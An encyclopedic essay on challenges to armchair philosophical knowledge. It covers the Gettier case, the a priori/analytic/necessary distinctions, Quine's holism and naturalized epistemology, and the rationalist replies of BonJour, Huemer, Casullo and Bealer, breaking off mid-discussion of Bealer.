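# Challenges to armchair knowledge from naturalism and experimental philosophy

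## What armchair methods are and how philosophers use them

Armchair methods are ways of answering a question by reflection, argument and imagined cases, without new observation or experiment. Philosophers have used them to ask what knowledge is, which acts are wrong and what it takes to have a mind. The naturalists who challenge these methods hold that philosophy is continuous with empirical science and has no separate source of knowledge. The American philosopher W. V. Quine is the best known of them. Since the early 2000s, experimental philosophers have studied how people judge the cases that philosophers imagine, and some of them conclude that these judgements are too unreliable to support the theories based on them.

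### The Gettier case

By the late 1950s A. J. Ayer and Roderick Chisholm had each defined knowledge, in slightly different words, as a true belief for which the believer has good enough grounds. Gettier (1963) replied in a three-page paper, *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*

Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore believes that Jones will get the job and has ten coins in his pocket, and he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job and, unknown to him, he also has ten coins in his pocket. The belief he deduced is therefore true, and he has strong evidence for it. But according to Gettier, Smith does not know it, because the coins in his own pocket make it true, while he bases it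 on his count of the coins in Jones's.

This is the method of cases, in which philosophers test a theory against judgements about described cases. A philosopher starts with a theory meant to hold without exception, here that knowledge is justified true belief. She then describes a situation that meets the theory's conditions. The situation need not be real, because the theory concerns what knowledge must be, so even one possible exception refutes it. Next she judges the case without relying on the theory, and concludes that Smith does not know. Because this judgement conflicts with the theory, she rejects the theory.

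Gettier also relied on two general assumptions, which he stated before telling the story. One is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The other is that justification carries over from a belief to whatever the believer correctly deduces from it. Both are armchair claims too, so his argument depends on more than the judgement about the case.

Written out as an argument, the reasoning looks like this:

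1. Someone could stand to a claim as Smith stands to the claim about the coins.
2. Necessarily, anyone who stands to a claim in that way has a justified true belief in it and does not know it.
3. So there could be a justified true belief that is not knowledge.

Line 3 contradicts the definition, which holds that, necessarily, a person knows something if and only if she has a justified true belief in it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logical Structure of the Method of Cases* sets out a problem with line 2 that the British philosopher Timothy Williamson raised. Gettier's story leaves a great deal unstated. Smith might have further evidence that undermines his grounds, perhaps that the president habitually lies, and then his belief is not justified. Or he might have separate, better evidence about the coins, and then he does know. Line 2 is therefore false, because it covers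 every way of filling in the story.

To repair the argument, Williamson replaces line 2 with a claim about what would be true if someone were in Smith's position. His critics object that such a claim is contingent and must be justified partly by experience, which would be surprising for a refutation that seemed to rest on reflection alone. Anna-Sara Malmgren proposes the weaker claim that it is possible for someone to be in Smith's position and have a justified true belief without knowledge. This is enough for the argument, though it brings the judgement close to simply denying the definition.

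Philosophers also use judgements about cases in this way outside the theory of knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) collects examples. A surgeon could save five patients by secretly killing a healthy visitor for her organs. Most writers judge that this would be wrong, which counts against the theory that the right act is whichever one maximises well-being. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the height of the sun, but the shadow does not explain the height. This is a problem for the view that to explain something is to deduce it from laws of nature. Or suppose that the citizens of China organised themselves to work together exactly as the parts of a brain do. Many philosophers judge that the nation would not have experiences, which counts against functionalism, the view that having a mental state is a matter of having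 the right functional organisation. Other considerations can outweigh the evidence from such judgements. Functionalists, for example, seldom deny that the judgement about China is intuitive, but they explain it away or adjust their theory to accommodate it.

In a summary of his book *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, Edouard Machery, a leading experimental critic, distinguishes two uses of cases. A philosopher may use the Gettier case to learn about knowledge itself, or to learn about the concept of knowledge and the meaning of the word "know". The difference affects what a survey could contribute. How ordinary speakers apply a word is clearly relevant to what the word means, but it is much less clear that their answers reveal what knowledge is.

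Philosophers who use armchair methods can also draw on science. Joshua Knobe counted highly cited articles in the philosophy of mind and found that only 11.5% ignored scientific findings altogether (reported in Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen 2026, *Experimental Philosophy*). The philosophy of mind has close ties to psychology, so this figure may not hold for other fields of philosophy.

### Three distinctions that come apart

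The debate over armchair knowledge uses three pairs of terms that are easy to confuse. Weatherson (2016) recounts in *Analytic-Synthetic and A Priori-A Posteriori* that the logical positivists of the early twentieth century held that all three pairs mark the same distinction.

A belief is *a priori* if its justification is independent of experience, and *a posteriori* if experience justifies it. Having an a priori belief can still require experience. Someone who had never experienced anything could not think about tigers, and so could not believe that all tigers are tigers. Weatherson gives the usual answer, that experience enables a person to have the thought but plays no part in justifying it. A truth that people can know a priori also does not have to be known that way. Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, points out that someone may believe a number is prime because a computer has given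 that answer. Her belief rests on what she knows about the machine and the laws of physics, even if another person could work out the same result by calculation.

An *analytic* sentence is true in virtue of meaning alone, and every other truth is *synthetic*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) contrasts the analytic "Pediatricians are doctors" with the synthetic "Pediatricians are rich", whose truth also depends on how much money pediatricians have. Quine attacked the distinction itself.

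The distinction between *necessary* and *contingent* truths concerns how things could have been, not what anyone knows. A contingent truth could have been false, but a necessary truth could not. Philosophers usually put this by saying that a necessary truth is true in all possible worlds.

Immanuel Kant's example of a truth that is a priori but not analytic was "7 + 5 = 12". He counted a statement as analytic only if its subject contains its predicate. *Knowledge, A Priori*, in the Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that he denied that the idea of seven plus five contains the idea of twelve. The example depends on this narrow notion of the analytic. The positivists used a wider one, on which a sentence is analytic if replacing words with synonyms turns it into a truth of logic, and they hoped to show that arithmetic is analytic in this sense.

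Kripke gave the best-known example of a necessary truth that is a posteriori. Ancient observers called a bright body in the evening sky "Hesperus" and one in the morning sky "Phosphorus". Astronomy later showed that both were the planet Venus. Kripke argues that a name picks out the same object in every possible world in which it picks out anything. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" therefore both refer to Venus even when we talk about how things might have been. Since Venus could not have failed to be Venus, Hesperus could not have failed to be Phosphorus. One can imagine people who give the two names to different planets, but they would be using the names differently than we do, and Hesperus would still be Phosphorus. Nobody could have discovered this necessary truth by reflection, because an observer with exactly the same evidence might have been looking at two planets.

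The Venus example also shows that a truth can be necessary without being analytic. Kripke stipulates that analytic truths are both necessary and a priori, so a necessary truth that only observation can establish is not analytic.

He also argued for the reverse combination, a contingent truth known a priori. Suppose someone fixes the length of a metre as the length of a certain stick at a certain time. She then knows, without measuring anything, that the stick is one metre long at that time. Yet the stick could have been a different length at that time if someone had heated it beforehand.

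These definitions are contested. In *Articulating the A Priori–A Posteriori Distinction*, Casullo collects complaints from four philosophers who doubt that the a priori is a coherent or important notion. Williamson, one of the four, allows only that the distinction is "handy enough for a rough initial description". Casullo thinks that all four have misdescribed the notion, and that a priori justification is justification by a nonexperiential process.

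### What philosophers mean by "intuition"

Many philosophers call the verdict on Smith an intuition, and some give intuitions great authority. Kripke, for example, regarded an idea's intuitive content as "very heavy evidence in favor of anything". An intuition is roughly a state in which a claim seems true to someone who has not consciously inferred it. Philosophers agree on little beyond that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intuition sorts their accounts into three families.

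An intuition can persist after someone gives up the corresponding belief, which is a problem for David Lewis's view that intuitions are simply opinions. It seems true that taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, and it still seems true to someone who has worked out that this principle, applied repeatedly, implies that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, two lines in an optical illusion can look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows they are equal.

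Peter van Inwagen suggested that some intuitions are tendencies that move us towards a belief without making us hold it. Ernest Sosa gave a more exact definition, on which having an intuition is being disposed to believe a claim merely on the basis of understanding it. This definition allows for intuition without belief. But a person driving in heavy traffic still has many such dispositions, and may not be having any intuitions.

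George Bealer holds that an intuition is an intellectual seeming, which is a distinct kind of conscious episode. His example is one of de Morgan's laws in logic (for instance, that "not both A and B" is equivalent to "not A or not B"). When a student first meets the law, it may seem neither true nor false, but after a moment's thought it just seems true. Williamson reports that when he considers the Gettier case, he finds no such seeming in himself, only a conscious inclination to believe.

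Whether intuitions are opinions or seemings affects what they could justify. If they are seemings comparable to perceptual experiences, they might give a person a first reason to believe something, which is what rationalists want from them. It is harder to see how an opinion could be a reason for itself. The choice also affects which experiments are relevant. A questionnaire collects opinions directly, but if intuitions are seemings that arise from a proper understanding of the claim, a defender can answer that participants' quick replies are something else. Sytsma and colleagues record several philosophers who give that answer.

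The phrase "intuitions are evidence" is ambiguous in a related way. It may mean that the evidence is the psychological fact that someone has a certain intuition. Anyone who holds this view has to explain why a fact about a mind should reveal anything about knowledge or morality. The phrase may instead mean that the evidence is what the person intuits, for example that Smith does not know. This reading does not require that explanation, but one may still ask what entitles anyone to the premise.

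Machery thinks critics can stay out of the argument about intuitions. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* he treats verdicts on cases as ordinary judgements, the same kind people make when reading a newspaper, and maintains that the method still fails. The neutral term for a study participant's verdict on a described case is therefore "case judgement", whether or not an intuition lies behind it.

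### What experimental philosophy is

*Experimental Philosophy* (Machery 2024) defines experimental philosophy broadly as the empirical study of empirical questions that matter to philosophy, and narrowly as the empirical study of philosophically important concepts and judgements. The field had forerunners, such as Arne Naess's work in the 1930s on what non-philosophers mean by "true", but it became a self-conscious research programme only in the early 2000s.

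Eric Schwitzgebel's work on missing library books fits the broad definition but not the narrow one. Aristotle wrote that the point of studying ethics is to become good, which makes sense only if studying ethics has that effect. Schwitzgebel checked the holdings of 32 academic libraries and found that obscure ethics books were more likely to be missing than comparable books in other areas of philosophy. Missing books are a crude measure of character, but the study shows that a philosopher can run an experiment without asking anyone about an imagined case.

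Most experimental philosophers ask people about cases, but for different purposes. Some want to know whether judgements about cases deserve the trust that philosophers place in them. They look for differences between groups of people, including over Gettier cases, and for changes in judgement when a case is presented differently. Some of them, the experimental critics, use such results to argue that the method of cases is unreliable and should be restricted.

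Others want to understand an ordinary concept for its own sake. In an experiment that Sytsma and colleagues describe, Jonathan Phillips, Luke Misenheimer and Knobe told participants about a woman named Maria who feels good nearly all the time and is satisfied with her life. In one version she is devoted to her children and friends, and in another she chases a shallow celebrity lifestyle. Participants who read the first version tended to agree strongly that she is happy, while those who read the second tended to disagree. Psychologists usually treat happiness as purely a matter of how a person feels, but the result suggests that the everyday concept is partly moral. Michael Prinzing and Barbara Fredrickson propose instead that the description of Maria's life changes what people think she feels. This dispute is about happiness and doesn't depend on whether the method of cases is sound.

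Sytsma and colleagues judge that this kind of explanatory work makes up most of the field, although the work on reliability gets most of the attention. Philosophers call the critical work the "negative programme", but "positive programme" has more than one meaning. Machery uses it for the study of concepts, while Sytsma and colleagues use it only for attempts to give the use of intuitions as evidence firmer empirical support.

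### The positions and the questions between them

Quine and the radical empiricists who follow him deny that there is any a priori justification. *A priori knowledge and justification, recent work on* (BonJour 2005) describes moderate empiricists as accepting it only for analytic truths. Rationalists hold that reason or understanding alone can justify some substantive beliefs as well. The seminar handout *Intuitions as Garden-Variety Counterfactual Judgments* (2007) presents Williamson as regarding verdicts on imagined cases as exercises of the everyday ability to judge what would happen if things were different. Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch deny that philosophers rely on intuitions as evidence, and say that they rely on arguments instead. The experimental critics would restrict the method of cases because they think it unreliable. Defenders who appeal to expertise reply that trained philosophers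 judge cases more reliably than the people experimenters usually study.

Reflection alone will not settle which of them is right, because they also disagree about three matters of fact. The first is whether people of different cultures, ages or genders judge the same case differently. The second is whether judgements shift when people see the cases in a different order or read the same facts in different words. The third is whether training in philosophy makes a person's judgements more reliable.

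## Quine's case that no knowledge is independent of experience

Empiricists hold that knowledge comes from experience, but they have always had trouble explaining logic and mathematics, because nobody runs an experiment to check that 7 + 5 = 12. The logical positivists answered that such truths are analytic, so anyone who knows the language can know them without looking at the world. By 1936, as Weatherson recounts, Quine had found a gap in this answer. Learning what "and" and "if" mean is not enough to know which sentences are truths of logic. A person must also work out what follows from those meanings, which already requires logic.

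Fifteen years later, in his better-known attack, *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, Quine (1951) argued that nobody had managed to explain what "analytic" means and that no statement is safe from revision in the light of experience.

### The search for a definition of "analytic"

Philosophers call two kinds of statement analytic. The first kind is a truth of logic, such as "No unmarried man is married", which stays true whatever words replace "man" and "married". The second kind includes "No bachelor is married", which becomes false if "lawyer" replaces "bachelor". It becomes a truth of logic only when "unmarried man" replaces "bachelor", and that replacement is justified because the two expressions are synonyms. Quine therefore asks what makes two expressions synonyms.

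Quine argues that a dictionary definition cannot be what makes "bachelor" and "unmarried man" synonyms, because the lexicographer who writes it is reporting how people already use the words. Scientists and philosophers sometimes define a word to sharpen it, but the new definition still has to match the old usage wherever the word was already clear, so it too relies on sameness of meaning. Quine accepts that someone who introduces a new symbol purely as an abbreviation does create a synonym, but few ordinary words began that way.

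He next considers whether two expressions are synonyms if swapping them never turns a truth into a falsehood, setting aside sentences about the words themselves, such as "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters". How strict this test is depends on the language. Suppose that every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa. In a language without words like "necessarily", the test is too weak, because swapping "creature with a heart" for "creature with a kidney" never turns a truth into a falsehood, although the phrases differ in meaning.

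Adding the word "necessarily" makes the substitution test strong enough to identify synonyms. "Necessarily, all and only bachelors are bachelors" is true, and it stays true if "unmarried men" replaces the second "bachelors". But "Necessarily, all and only creatures with hearts are creatures with hearts" becomes false if "creatures with kidneys" replaces the second "creatures with hearts". However, "necessarily" must here mean something like "it is analytic that", so only a person who already understands "analytic" can apply the test. The reasoning is therefore close to circular, and Quine compares it to "a closed curve in space".

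Rudolf Carnap, the positivist whom Quine had most in mind, worked with artificial languages, whose inventors can write down explicit "semantical rules". If the rules list the language's analytic sentences, a reader knows which sentences are called analytic but not what "analytic" means. If the rules instead merely list certain sentences as true, "analytic" can be defined as "true according to the rules". But there are many ways to list truths, so the reader has to know what makes a particular list a list of semantical rules. Quine could find nothing that did so except the heading on the page. In the 1961 edition he compared such rules to the postulates of a theory, and wrote that asking which truths are really the postulates is like asking which points in Ohio are starting points.

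Grice and Strawson (1956) argue in *In Defense of a Dogma* that Quine was asking for too much. They point out that philosophers largely agree on which sentences to call analytic, including sentences they have never met before, which would be odd if there were no difference for them to notice. Denying the difference, they argue, also threatens the idea of meaning itself, because if it makes no sense to say that two sentences mean the same, then it makes no sense to say that a sentence means anything. And Quine wanted a definition that avoids all related terms, a test that many useful words would fail. Perhaps nobody can define "morally wrong" without using "blameworthy" or something similar, but few people conclude that both are senseless.

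Grice and Strawson offer an informal explanation instead. A man says that his neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic. His listener does not believe him, but she would have to if the child explained the theory and answered questions about it. Another man says that his neighbour's three-year-old is an adult, and insists that he means it literally. The listener does not know what she is supposed to disbelieve, and no child he could show her would make her accept that he was literally right.

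The example shows a real difference in how people react, but it is less clear that this is a difference between truths of meaning and truths of fact. Grice and Strawson themselves admit that people who hold a mistaken theory could agree about new cases even if nothing had the property they thought they were detecting. Pigden similarly objects in *Two Dogmatists* that philosophers' shared ability to draw the distinction does not show that it rests on a real difference. A Quinean can say that "no three-year-old is an adult" is just a belief so settled that nobody can imagine giving it up.

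Still, circularity alone is a weak objection to a concept. Weatherson adds that the objection is especially strange coming from Quine, who thought that beliefs support one another and so should not have minded circularity among the most central ones. A naturalist ought to ask whether linguistics or psychology has any use for meanings. Quine later argued that science can do without them, but his argument relied on behaviourism, and Weatherson thinks it looks unsuccessful without that assumption.

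### Holism and the fate of Euclid

Quine considers one more definition of analyticity, and his reason for rejecting it is the basis of his own view. If the meaning of a statement consists in the experiences that would count for or against it, then an analytic statement is one that is confirmed whatever happens. Quine rejects the assumption that each statement has its own set of confirming experiences. He writes that experience tests our statements "not individually but only as a corporate body". Philosophers call this view *holism*. The French physicist Pierre Duhem had earlier defended a version of it for physics.

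The history of geometry illustrates it well. For two thousand years mathematicians took Euclid's geometry to describe space, and Kant thought that people know it a priori. One of its theorems is that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Imagine an astronomer who tests this on a huge triangle whose sides are rays of light. To predict that she will measure 180 degrees, she needs at least three assumptions:

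1. Space is Euclidean.
2. Light travels in straight lines.
3. Her instruments measure angles correctly.

If she measures more than 180 degrees, she can conclude that at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which one.

Physicists faced a choice of this kind. During an eclipse in 1919, British astronomers found that starlight bends as it passes the sun, by roughly the amount Einstein's general theory of relativity predicted. Three such rays enclosing the sun would make a triangle with slightly more than 180 degrees. Physicists could have kept Euclid's geometry by giving up the second assumption and supposing that forces bend light and distort measuring rods. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had argued, before Einstein, that such adjustments would always be possible. He expected physicists to prefer them because Euclid's geometry is the simplest. In Einstein's theory, light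 instead follows the straightest paths there are, and space near the sun is not Euclidean. The geometry is more complicated, but physicists judged the theory as a whole to be simpler.

The episode illustrates the two famous claims of "Two Dogmas", that "any statement can be held true come what may" if one adjusts enough of the others, and that "no statement is immune to revision". Quine accepted that people revise some beliefs more readily than others. Someone who finds no brick houses on Elm Street will give up the belief that there are some, because this disturbs few other beliefs, whereas giving up a law of logic would disturb nearly all of them. Yet he thought that even logic could change. His example was a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law of the excluded middle, according to which either a statement or its negation is true. He asked how this differed in principle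 from Einstein's theory replacing Newton's.

A defender of analytic truth can reasonably reply that physicists gave up only the claim that physical space satisfies Euclid's axioms, which was never analytic. It is still true that if something satisfies those axioms, the angles of its triangles add up to 180 degrees. The example gives a reason for caution about armchair knowledge, because it shows that a claim can seem certain on reflection for centuries and still be false. But it doesn't show that the "if ... then" claim, or the logic behind it, could also be false. For that Quine needs his quantum example, and few physicists took up the proposal. He also held that someone who changes the laws of logic has changed the subject, which seems to conflict with calling them revisable. Several writers have objected to this, though Bryant argues that the conflict is only apparent.

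### From revisability to the a priori

"Two Dogmas" barely mentions the a priori. Topey explains in *Quinean Holism, Analyticity, and Diachronic Rational Norms* that Quine was writing for fellow empiricists, who thought that only analytic truths could be known a priori. On their view, if there were no analytic truths, nothing could be known a priori. Rationalists think that reason can also establish truths that are not analytic, so Quine's followers need a further argument against them. Quine's followers argue that experience could give someone good reason to abandon any belief, so no belief is independent of experience.

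Philip Kitcher once argued similarly that a priori knowledge would have to be immune to refutation by experience, and that since no knowledge is immune, none is a priori. In *Articulating the A Priori–A Posteriori Distinction*, Casullo replies that a belief can be vulnerable to experience without resting on it. Suppose a student has worked through a proof, and a leading mathematician then wrongly tells her that it contains a mistake. Hearing this may remove her justification for believing the theorem, but it does not follow that her justification came from experience. Kitcher has since conceded that his original defence of the immunity requirement fails. This is a serious difficulty for the Quinean, because universal revisability would rule out a priori certainty but not more modest a priori justification.

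David Chalmers also wants to defend the possibility of certainty. He begins with a point from Grice and Strawson, that a person may give up a sentence because she now thinks that what it said is false, or because its words have changed their meaning. If "bachelor" came to mean "sociable man", people would stop saying that all bachelors are unmarried, but nobody would have refuted the old belief. Quine can object that this appeals to meaning, the notion he is questioning. Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, therefore tries to distinguish the two cases using probabilities.

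A person's *credence* in a sentence is her confidence in it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her credence in a sentence S *given* some evidence E is her confidence in S on the supposition that E is true. According to the standard Bayesian rule, when she learns E and nothing else of relevance, she should update so that

new credence in S = old credence in S given E.

In *Constructing the World, Chapter 7*, a handout on the argument, Chalmers applies the rule to an example from Hilary Putnam. Let S be "All cats are animals", and let E be evidence that the furry creatures in people's houses are robots controlled from Mars. Chalmers speaks only of high and low credences, so the numbers here are invented to make the comparison easier to follow. Suppose Anna and Ben both start with a credence of 0.99 in S.

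Anna's credence in S given E is 0.05 from the start, because she has always thought that if the creatures in our houses were robots, then cats would be robots. When she learns E, her credence in S falls to 0.05, as the rule requires. She has learned something surprising, and there is no reason to think she means anything new by "cat". But evidence could always have overturned her belief in S, so S was never a priori for her in the sense that allows certainty.

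Ben's credence in S given E is 0.97. He has always thought that if those creatures were robots, they would not be cats, and it would still be true that all cats are animals. When he learns E, his credence in S also falls to 0.05, though under the rule it should have fallen only from 0.99 to 0.97. If E was all he learned, Chalmers sees two possible explanations. Ben may have been irrational, either in his original estimate or in his response to the evidence. We could then conclude nothing about S, since an irrational person can reject anything. Otherwise, the meaning of "cat" has changed for him and now covers whatever the furry creatures in houses turn out to be, so he has not given up what he used to believe.

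Every sentence can be rationally revised without changing its meaning only if, for each sentence, some evidence would make a rational person's credence in it low, as in Anna's case. Chalmers thinks that Quine gives no grounds for this. The matching claim, that every sentence can rationally be held true whatever the evidence, is even less plausible, because it would require credence in every sentence to be high given any evidence. Fred, for example, says that all bachelors are untidy. When shown a tidy unmarried man of 25, he replies that bachelors have to be over 30. Unless he would have said so before seeing the man, he too has broken the rule.

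Quineans have several answers. Topey argues that Chalmers has misread the two famous claims, which concern what a person can believe *consistently*. Quine never said that every consistent set of beliefs is reasonable, and in a later book with J. S. Ullian he remarked that holding on to a hypothesis sometimes "requires madness". *Quinean Updates*, a 2018 reply to Chalmers, also argues that the claims, properly understood, are largely consistent with the Bayesian rule.

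Topey also denies that a rational person ever breaks the rule by changing what a word means. People can choose their words well or badly, and new evidence can make it sensible to use a word differently. So when Ben supposes that E is true, he should also consider how he ought to use "cat" in that case. If he ought to apply it to the robots, his credence in S given E should have been low all along. If not, he was wrong to reject S later. Either way, Ben is irrational in an ordinary way, so there is no rational behavior for a change of meaning to explain.

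Chalmers could object that choosing words is a practical matter, separate from what the evidence supports. Quine rejected that separation, and thought that people also choose theories for their simplicity and usefulness. Topey's answer therefore works well for a committed Quinean, but gives others little reason to become one. Topey also reports Robert Rupert's objection that human beings often cannot foresee how an experience would affect them, so the rule describes an idealised thinker. A naturalist may doubt that such a thinker tells us much about human knowledge.

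Neither side has proved its strongest claim. Chalmers shows how a sentence could be a priori even though people might someday stop accepting it, but he does not show that any particular sentence would survive all possible evidence. Topey grants that the naturalist's case is also inconclusive. Quine's standards apply to whole systems of belief, so there is no reason to exempt any one sentence from revision in advance, but some sentence might still belong to the best system whatever the evidence.

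### Psychology in place of foundations

In *Epistemology Naturalized*, Quine (1969) asks what should become of epistemology, the theory of knowledge, if all this is right. Empiricists had hoped to translate talk of physical objects into talk of sense experience, and to prove the truths of science from sense experience. Hume had already seen that the second goal was hopeless, because even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed.

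Translation looked more promising, and in 1928 Carnap attempted it using logic and set theory. He explained how to assign colours and other qualities to points in space and time so that the whole arrangement fits experience as well as possible, and how to revise the assignments as more experience comes in. Quine objects that this procedure never yields a translation of any single sentence about a physical object. Holism explains why, since such a sentence has consequences for experience only in combination with many others.

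Quine asks, "Why not settle for psychology?" People start from stimulation of their sense organs and end up with theories about atoms and galaxies, and scientists can investigate how. They might study how a child learns her first words by hearing them in the presence of the things they refer to. Earlier philosophers would have thought it circular to use science to explain how science rests on evidence. Quine replies that the circularity matters only to someone who still hopes to justify science from outside.

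This programme does not answer the sceptic, who demands proof that he is not a brain in a vat. *Naturalism and Rationality* suggests that Quine could dismiss that complaint by saying he never aimed to answer the sceptic. It finds more worrying the objection that psychologists describe how people form beliefs but cannot say how they ought to. In *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology"?*, Jaegwon Kim gave this objection its best-known form. He says that epistemologists since Descartes have looked for the criteria by which people ought to accept or reject beliefs. If a long run of losses causes a gambler to expect a win, a psychologist could explain his expectation completely without saying whether the losses are evidence for it. Kim thinks that evidence and justification are normative notions, and that a study which drops them is no longer about knowledge.

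Quine's answer, which Topey quotes, is that norms survive as a branch of engineering, "the technology of anticipating sensory stimulation". An engineer who knows how steel behaves can say how one ought to build a bridge if it is to stay up. Similarly, someone who knows how perception and inference work can say how one ought to form beliefs if they are to yield correct predictions. The gambler should stop reasoning as he does because people who reason that way predict badly. Quine's own example was the advice to distrust telepaths and soothsayers, which depends on the scientific finding that information about the world reaches people only through their senses. *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"* points out that he pursued such questions from "Two Dogmas" to his late work, so he had not abandoned them in 1969.

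The engineering reply refutes the charge that a naturalist can give no advice. But it takes the aim of prediction for granted, and Kim was partly asking what makes a belief worthy of acceptance at all.

### Kornblith and Devitt

Hilary Kornblith applies naturalism to the method of cases in *Knowledge and Its Place in Nature* (2002). He argues that epistemologists should study knowledge itself, not our concept of it, much as chemists study gold and not the concept of gold. Biologists already use knowledge to explain animal behaviour. For example, they explain how a plover leads a predator away from her nest partly by her knowledge of where the predator is. Kornblith thinks such explanations work because animals have reliable ways of forming true beliefs, without which they could not meet their needs. He concludes that knowledge is reliably produced true belief, and that this is an empirical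 discovery.

On this view, Gettier's verdict that Smith lacks knowledge is like one of the samples a geologist starts with. She needs some samples to begin her investigation, but may later find that one of them is fool's gold. A critic can ask how Kornblith knows that the plover has the same thing that Gettier says Smith lacks, since deciding this seems to require a judgement about cases. Kornblith can accept that it does, provided that the judgement is as open to correction as any other starting point.

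Michael Devitt's target is the a priori as such. In "There Is No A Priori" (2005) he makes two complaints about it. One is that nobody needs it. If whole theories face experience together, then logic and mathematics share in the support that successful theories receive, and there is nothing left for a second kind of justification to do. The other is that nobody has explained it. Rationalists have not said how thought alone could put a person in touch with the facts. Devitt doubts that an appeal to meaning would help, because people can use the word "bachelor" perfectly well without knowing any theory of what it means. Even someone who had such a theory would need logic to get from it to "all bachelors are unmarried", which is the gap that Quine found in 1936. (Williamson also plays down the a priori, but because of the way experience shapes our skill in judging cases.)

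### What tells us which revision is best

Devitt's first complaint is sound only if holism can account for all justification, and the rationalist Laurence BonJour argues that it cannot. When experience conflicts with a system of beliefs, many revisions would restore consistency. Topey lists the standards by which Quine would choose between them: simplicity, familiarity (continuity with earlier beliefs), the range of a system's predictions, and how easily it extends to new phenomena. In *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998), BonJour asks why anyone should think that a system that does well by these standards is more likely to be true.

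Geometry shows why this is hard to answer from experience. A physicist who kept Euclid and added distorting forces could predict the same measurements as Einstein. The measurements therefore could not show which system was true, or that the simpler of two such systems is more likely to be true. Treating the preference for simplicity as one more belief in the system does not help, because if any belief is open to revision, someone who likes the other geometry can revise that preference. BonJour concludes that there must be some a priori reason to trust the standards. Otherwise no revision is better justified than any other, and holism leads to scepticism.

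Quine would not accept the demand for a further reason. People believe in physical objects because the belief helps them to organise their experience, and "such, then, at bottom, is what evidence is". He compared the inquirer to a sailor who has to repair his boat while afloat. Naturalists start with the standards they already have and change them if they work badly, and the history of science gives them some information about which ones have worked well. BonJour can fairly reply that inferring future success from past success relies on the same standards the naturalist is defending, but Quine had said in 1969 that he no longer minded this kind of circularity.

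How much this problem damages Quine's case depends partly on whether his critics can avoid it. If every defence of our most basic standards has to rely on those standards, his critics have the same problem. BonJour believes they can avoid it, because he thinks a person can sometimes see directly, by reason alone, that a conclusion follows or that a claim must be true.

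## The rationalist case for a priori insight

Nothing can be red all over and green all over at the same time. BonJour thinks that anyone who understands this claim can see that it is true without inspecting further coloured objects. They have in mind what it is to be red and what it is to be green, and see that one excludes the other. He calls this *rational insight*. The Information Philosopher's *Laurence BonJour* quotes a self-profile in which he distinguishes it from a hunch, because a person with an insight also sees, at least in part, why the claim has to be true.

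The sentence "Whatever is red all over is not blue" is awkward for moderate empiricists, who limit the a priori to analytic truths. In *Analyticity Reconsidered*, Paul Boghossian (1996) points out that swapping synonyms does not turn it into a truth of logic, because colour words do not seem to break down into simpler ones.

Most earlier rationalists thought that insight was infallible, but BonJour holds that experience can count against an apparent insight and even outweigh it. The fate of Euclid's geometry therefore does not refute his view.

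### Inference beyond observation

BonJour's main argument is that even beliefs that seem purely empirical depend on a priori reasons when they go beyond what has been observed. Suppose a doctor has seen a drug work in 200 patients and expects it to work in the next one. Her observations cover only the 200, so she needs a reason to believe that if the drug worked in those patients, it will probably work in this one. She has not observed that this conditional is true. She may recall that such predictions have succeeded before, but relying on that now would again go beyond her observations. BonJour concludes that her reason for believing the conditional must be a priori, and that without such reasons nobody would have any reason to believe anything about the future, the distant past or the laws of nature.

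Huemer, in *There Is No Pure Empirical Reasoning*, puts a similar argument in terms of probability. An example adapted from Nelson Goodman shows how it works. Let A be "emeralds are always green", and let B be "emeralds are green until the year 2100 and blue from then on". By the standard rules of probability,

odds on A over B after the evidence = (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true) × odds on A over B before the evidence.

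Every emerald examined so far has been green, as both hypotheses predict, so the fraction in brackets equals 1. The odds will stay the same however many emeralds people examine before 2100. Anyone who now thinks A far more likely than B must have thought so before looking. Huemer argues that observation, logic and the analysis of concepts cannot justify such starting points. An empiricist may reply that they need no justification, but then it is hard to say what is wrong with someone who starts out favouring B.

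Casullo (2000) replies in *The Coherence of Empiricism* that BonJour's argument can be turned against rationalism. If experience cannot justify a general principle because people experience only particular things, then rational insight must reach beyond particular things. BonJour says that it does, because in thought we grasp the properties themselves, such as redness or triangularity. He suggests that a thought about triangles somehow contains triangularity as an ingredient, without being triangular. Casullo answers that this would explain at most how a thought can be about triangular things, which people can also see. BonJour admits that his account is incomplete on this point.

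Casullo makes the same kind of reply to BonJour's complaint that Quine could give no independent reason to think that simple, well-connected systems of belief are likely to be true. Asked for an independent reason to trust insight, BonJour says that an insight is an excellent reason in its own right, and that asking for more begs the question. A Quinean can say the same about simplicity and coherence. Casullo seems right that neither side has the advantage. He advises rationalists to look for empirical support. If psychologists could identify the state of mind that rationalists call insight, and show that the beliefs it produces are usually true, empiricists would have to take insight seriously. This work has hardly begun, partly because rationalists describe the state so differently. Some say that a person in this state finds the falsehood of a claim unthinkable, others only that the claim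 seems true to the person.

### Bealer on evidence and concepts

Bealer, who takes intuitions to be intellectual seemings, adds that a *rational* intuition presents its content as necessary. For example, when it seems that a claim implies the denial of its own denial, it also seems that this must be so. Most people feel sure that a house will fall if someone digs away the ground beneath it, but Bealer does not count this as a rational intuition, because the house could conceivably stay where it is.

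Bealer (1999), in *A Theory of the A Priori*, argues that empiricists who reject this kind of evidence defeat themselves. He attributes three principles to Quine's followers:

1. A person's evidence consists of her experiences or observations.
2. A theory is justified for her if and only if it belongs to the simplest overall theory that explains most of that evidence.
3. That overall theory is natural science, together with the logic and mathematics it needs.

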